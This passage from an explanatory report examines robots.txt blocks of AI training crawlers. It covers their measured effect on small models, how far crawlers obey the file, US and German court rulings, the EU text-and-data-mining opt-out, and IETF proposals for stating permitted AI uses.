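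The effect was larger for some kinds of knowledge. The model trained without the blocked sites did worse on questions about facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead it. It also answered 27.5% of questions about Times articles correctly, compared with 28.9% for the other model. Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would get 25% right, and neither model had learned much from the articles.

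Medicine showed the clearest loss in a second experiment. Fan and colleagues took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens that excluded the blocked sites, then trained it on another 100 billion tokens with or without blocked medical sites such as WebMD. The model scored 63.0% with the medical sites and 61.4% without them on a test of biomedical research questions, and 46.9% with them and 44.5% without them on a test of health and science facts. In a shorter version of the experiment, the medical pages didn't help on the first test and barely helped on the second, so the evidence for a loss is modest. A loss is plausible because, among the 50 sites whose blocking removed the most documents from the dataset, the medical sites held about 10 billion tokens and the news sites only about 1 billion.

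The main weakness of these tests is that the models were small. Fan and colleagues point out that larger models retain more of the text they are trained on, and so may lose more when a source is removed. The results show that a developer could respect the blocks of January 2025 and still train a small model about as well, but they are much weaker evidence about the far larger models that AI companies sell.

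Blocks can also change which sources a dataset draws on, even if test scores stay the same. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55% of news outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 4% of those rated low. They also compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the larger dataset from which FineWeb-Edu was selected. The share of tokens from highly rated outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from strongly partisan outlets on both the left and the right rose. The blocks probably contributed, but the comparison starts three years before most of them, and Common Crawl's selection of pages also varies between crawls.

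Educational quality, by contrast, did not fall. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored samples from every FineWeb release since 2015 with the model used to select FineWeb-Edu. An average of 8.3% of tokens scored high enough for inclusion before 2022, compared with 9.7% since then.

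## Whether a robots.txt rule can give or refuse consent

A robots.txt file expresses an owner's decision about AI training poorly, but the best-known training crawlers mostly obey it. A refusal has more legal force in the European Union than in the United States. Whether a developer should treat a robots.txt rule as the owner's decision depends on all three of these facts.

### What the file can express

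Robots.txt became the usual way to refuse AI training because it is free, crawlers can read it without human help, and nearly every large site has the file. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of C4's largest domains without it fell from 20% in 2016 to almost zero in 2024. Few sites use newer signals. In October 2024, Liu, Luo and colleagues checked the 10,000 most popular websites for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025) and found only 17 that used "noai", a tag that asks AI developers not to train on a page.

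A site owner has to know a crawler's name to refuse it, and many don't keep up. Among sites that fully blocked at least one of the seven organisations in "Consent in Crisis", 91.5% blocked OpenAI but only about 52% blocked Meta. Owners who blocked OpenAI but not Meta probably didn't know the name of Meta's crawler, since few can have wanted to give Meta the text they refused OpenAI. Longpre and colleagues also found that 4.5% of sites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but not ClaudeBot, its real crawler. These owners evidently meant to refuse Anthropic but used the wrong names.

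A robots.txt file can also contradict a site's terms of service. In the C4 head sample, 35.1% of tokens came from sites with terms against crawling but no robots.txt file, and 20.3% from sites with a restrictive file but no terms. These figures are hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that almost all of these domains had both documents by 2024, unless "no file" and "no terms" include documents without relevant restrictions. Either way, a crawler that reads only robots.txt will copy a lot of text from sites whose terms forbid crawling.

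A work's author often has no control over the robots.txt file. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt, although more than 97% wanted some way to keep crawlers out. They also examined the websites of 1,182 members of two American artists' associations. More than three quarters used one of eight hosting services, most of which did not let customers edit the file. Squarespace offered a simple switch to disallow AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists using Squarespace had turned it on. Carbonmade blocked GPTBot and CCBot for all its customers, whether or not they had asked.

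A robots.txt file that allows crawling is weak evidence that an author agrees to AI training, and Longpre and colleagues take no position on whether it implies consent. Publishers also can't state a price in the file. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites removed their rules against GPTBot, many after their publishers signed licensing deals with OpenAI.

### Whether crawlers obey it

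Liu and colleagues tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt on two websites of their own. One site's file barred all crawlers, and the other's barred each AI crawler by name. The researchers linked to both sites from pages they controlled and logged every visit from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven obeyed the file: CCBot, GPTBot, OpenAI's search crawler, ClaudeBot, and the crawlers of Amazon, Apple and Meta. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file but crawled the site anyway. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages at the request of ChatGPT users, visited once without fetching the file.

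Other crawlers that fetch pages for chatbots obeyed robots.txt much less often. In November 2024, the researchers asked AI assistants to open the test pages. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products obeyed the file. But among 23 crawlers that other companies ran for apps in ChatGPT's store, only one followed the file, and 20 never requested it. These crawlers fetch pages to answer users' questions, not to collect training data, so the test shows little about how text gets into datasets.

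The experiment supports Skrenta's statement that CCBot follows robots.txt. It is weaker evidence about AI companies in general, because it covered two small sites and could identify only crawlers that did not disguise themselves. Courthouse News reports that Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, alleges that GPTBot's visits to some of its sites rose even though it had blocked the crawler. According to *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), Cloudflare described in August 2025 how the AI search company Perplexity used undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had blocked its official one.

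Newer figures suggest that violations are common. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) cites a TollBit report that 30% of all scrapes in late 2025 broke explicit robots.txt rules. TollBit sells publishers tools for charging AI bots, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026) gives a figure of 15% for Europe, but as a share of AI fetchers rather than page requests. A few busy crawlers could account for most of the violations, so a publisher can't use either figure to predict whether a particular crawler will obey.

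### What US courts have decided

Ziff Davis sued OpenAI and argued that ignoring robots.txt is illegal in itself. It relied on section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. To qualify, a measure must require people to apply information (such as a password), a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work.

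Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed the claim on December 15, 2025. He compared robots.txt to a sign that asks visitors to "keep off the grass", which does not control access to a lawn. Ziff Davis then asked to add further allegations, including that reputable crawlers obey the file by default and that OpenAI had reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it. Stein (2025) refused in an order three days later in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. He reasoned that even if all of this were true, the file would stop only crawlers whose makers had chosen to follow it. Koster and his co-authors had similarly written that their rules do not authorize access.

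The ruling covers only section 1201. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that robots.txt might still matter in a claim for trespass, though scrapers will now cite Stein's comparison in their defence. Its search of a large case-law database found only 17 decisions that mention robots.txt or robot exclusion. *Is Your Site's Robots.txt Giving Content to AI Models for Free?*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, adds that the file can help prove that a scraper knew it lacked permission, if the site also used technical barriers.

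Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, argue that a robots.txt file can form a contract. The site owner makes an offer by posting the file, and the crawler's operator accepts by having the crawler read it and take the pages. Both sides must also gain something, and Chang and He suggest that the site gains visibility and traffic. This is plausible for a search engine's crawler but not for CCBot, which sends the site no readers. The theory also seems to require that the operator knew the terms, so it would work better against a crawler that reads the file and ignores it than against one that never opens it.

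Chang and He also discuss *Field v. Google*, a 2006 ruling that supports treating silence as permission. The court found that an author had given Google an implied license to show stored copies of his pages because he knew how to prevent it and had not done so. Chang and He conclude that site owners are expected to use robots.txt if they want to avoid giving such a license. The argument is weaker for AI training on older pages, because few owners knew about that use when they posted the pages.

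A company's promise to follow robots.txt may bind it more than the file does. Reddit sued Anthropic in California, alleging among other things that Anthropic publicly claimed to honour robots.txt while ignoring it on Reddit. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in March 2026. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), the judge held that federal copyright law does not displace the claim about this promise. The ruling lets Reddit pursue the claim but does not decide whether it is true. Any operator that advertises its compliance, as Common Crawl does, could face a similar claim if it ignored robots.txt.

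The larger question is whether AI training needs permission at all. US law allows some copying without the owner's consent as fair use, and OpenAI and Microsoft say training qualifies. In September 2026, the parties in the combined lawsuits against the two companies, including the Times's, asked Stein to decide the question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6 but had not yet ruled. Digital Content Next and the News/Media Alliance, the two trade bodies that wrote to Common Crawl, filed briefs supporting the publishers. The US Justice Department supports OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

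The news publishers also allege that OpenAI obtained pages through another company, much as a developer can through Common Crawl. They say Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of its Bing search index between 2019 and 2022 and then secretly ran a crawler for OpenAI (PayAuthors, *News publishers' summary-judgment brief*, 2026). The court has not ruled on these allegations.

If Stein decides that training is fair use, a refusal in robots.txt will have no effect under copyright law in these cases. If he decides that it isn't, OpenAI needed permission, and the lack of a block would help OpenAI only if the court treated it as an implied license.

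### The opt-out in European law

In the European Union, a refusal can have legal force if it takes the right form. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The permission doesn't apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved this use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Article 3 separately permits research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders can't withdraw that permission. Recital 105 of the EU's AI Act confirms that developers of general-purpose models need authorization to mine works whose rightsholders have opted out.

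The directive does not name robots.txt, and German courts have disagreed about what counts as machine-readable. The main German case concerns LAION, a nonprofit that built its image dataset from Common Crawl. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued because LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from an agency whose terms prohibited automated copying. In September 2024, the Hamburg regional court ruled for LAION under the research exception. It also suggested that a refusal in ordinary language might be machine-readable, since software can now interpret such text. The higher court in Hamburg upheld the result in December 2025, but held that Kneschke had not shown that software could have interpreted the agency's terms in 2021, when LAION copied the picture.

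The higher court's reasoning makes robots.txt a safer way to opt out than terms of service, at least for copying done before language models could read contracts. This matters for C4, where far more text comes from sites that refuse crawling in their terms than from sites that refuse it in robots.txt. Lee and colleagues go further and call robots.txt legally enforceable in Germany, with exceptions for research. The Hamburg case gives their claim limited support, because the decision depended on an agency's written terms. It also leaves open whether a rule against GPTBot alone reserves the owner's rights against every other developer.

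The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits companies that sign it to respect robots.txt. Liu and colleagues note that the first draft, in late 2024, already included this requirement, and the final version of July 2025 kept it. The commitment covers crawlers that a company runs itself or has others run on its behalf. A developer that downloads Common Crawl's archive does neither, so the commitment doesn't clearly apply to it.

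### Opt-in or opt-out

Digital Content Next told Common Crawl in June 2026 that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", as Tobitt reported. In the United States this is partly right, because authors have copyright as soon as they write something down and don't have to announce it. But fair use applies whether or not the author objects, so the statement doesn't settle whether Common Crawl or its users need permission. EU copyright law does have an opt-out system for commercial text and data mining.

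Skrenta's best-known defence of Common Crawl is that publishers who didn't want their content on the internet shouldn't have put it there. This is a poor argument, because publishing an article for readers does not mean agreeing to let others copy and distribute it. A better argument for opt-out is the practical one that Common Crawl could not ask the owners of the tens of millions of domains it visits for permission. By October 2024, only 79 of about 40,000 consistently popular sites had a rule that expressly allowed GPTBot, according to Liu and colleagues. An archive restricted to sites with such a rule for CCBot would probably be almost empty.

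However, low opt-out rates can't be read as agreement, since some artists wanted to refuse but never turned on the switch. Most owners do nothing under either system, so whoever sets the default largely decides the outcome. Cloudflare, whose services are used by more than 20% of the web, has begun to set such defaults. Chowdhury reports that from September 15, 2026, it would block training crawlers on pages with advertising at every newly added site unless the owner chose otherwise.

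Because a new rule leaves the existing archive unchanged, Common Crawl's defence of opt-out is stronger for new crawls than for old ones.

Macpherson of Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, and Tumadóttir of Creative Commons, a licensing nonprofit, warn that when publishers close their sites, large AI developers and rightsholders may profit from exclusive deals while everyone else loses access. Longpre and colleagues report that many owners now close their sites to all crawlers because listing each AI crawler is too much work. Among sites that blocked any of the seven organisations, 32.3% also blocked the Internet Archive. Much of the loss to research arises because robots.txt can't distinguish between uses, so Longpre and colleagues propose letting owners specify uses instead of crawlers.

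### Proposals that state permitted uses

The IETF, which made robots.txt a formal standard, set up a working group on AI preferences in January 2025. The group thought it was nearly finished that September, but several participants then raised the basic objection that AI is a technique rather than a purpose. Search engines use AI throughout their work, so a publisher that refused all AI might also disappear from search results. In *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the IETF announced a new approach based on purposes. Minutes of the IETF AIPREF Working Group describe this approach as "back to square one", and in 2026 the group cut the most disputed terms.

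A draft of August 19, 2026, by Keller and Thomson (2026), *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, covers only two uses. "AI model training" means using a work to change the parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. "Search" means helping users find the original page, with a link and without a summary. A newspaper could refuse training and allow search with this line:

```
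train-ai=n, search=y
```

Under Keller and Thomson's proposal, a site's preference is "unknown" for any use it doesn't mention, and they take no position on what a developer should then assume. The proposal would therefore make refusals clearer without settling whether silence is consent.

Such a line would suit Common Crawl better than a block does. The newspaper could let CCBot in, and a developer that found the article in the archive could see that its owner had refused its use for training generative models. A linguist could still count the words in the article, and a researcher could still use it to train a hate speech classifier, because a classifier does not generate content. However, this would work only if everyone who filtered or republished the text passed the preference on.

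The proposal was still a draft in late 2026. Keller and Thomson warn that it does not reflect a consensus of the working group, which had listed August 2026 as its target. Chowdhury compares it with several other proposals, including one of his own:

| Proposal | What a site can state or check | What happens if a crawler doesn't comply | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF AI preferences | Whether it allows AI training and search | Nothing | Working drafts |
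| Cloudflare's Content Signals | How fully others may use a page | Nothing | One company's convention |
| Web Bot Auth | Which operator sent a crawler, by digital signature | The server can refuse it | IETF working draft |
| Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl | A price for each page | Cloudflare withholds the page | Private test |
| terms.txt | Permitted purposes and prices | The site's own server withholds the page | Chowdhury's prototype |

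Proposals that let a server withhold pages protect them better than a stated preference does, but only until the crawler has a copy. Chowdhury acknowledges that no web protocol can prevent a developer from training on a page it has lawfully received.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, opposes the IETF's work on preferences and Web Bot Auth. In a June 2026 essay that Techdirt republished, the EFF's Tori Noble argues that the proposals would give website operators "veto power" over lawful uses such as investigative journalism, archiving and tools for people with disabilities. Noble warns that the preferences could become legally binding in some countries. Noble considers Web Bot Auth more dangerous, because sites could use it to admit only approved crawlers and charge them for access, which would shut out archivists and researchers who can't pay.

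Keller and Thomson's draft answers part of the objection to preferences, because it leaves each recipient free to decide whether to follow them and does not affect exceptions to copyright. An American archive that relies on fair use could therefore disregard a refusal as lawfully as it can now. But Keller and Thomson also intend the vocabulary for countries where a stated preference creates legal obligations. In the EU, `train-ai=n` would probably count as a machine-readable opt-out, so Noble's warning is justified there for commercial developers. Research organisations would keep their separate exception.
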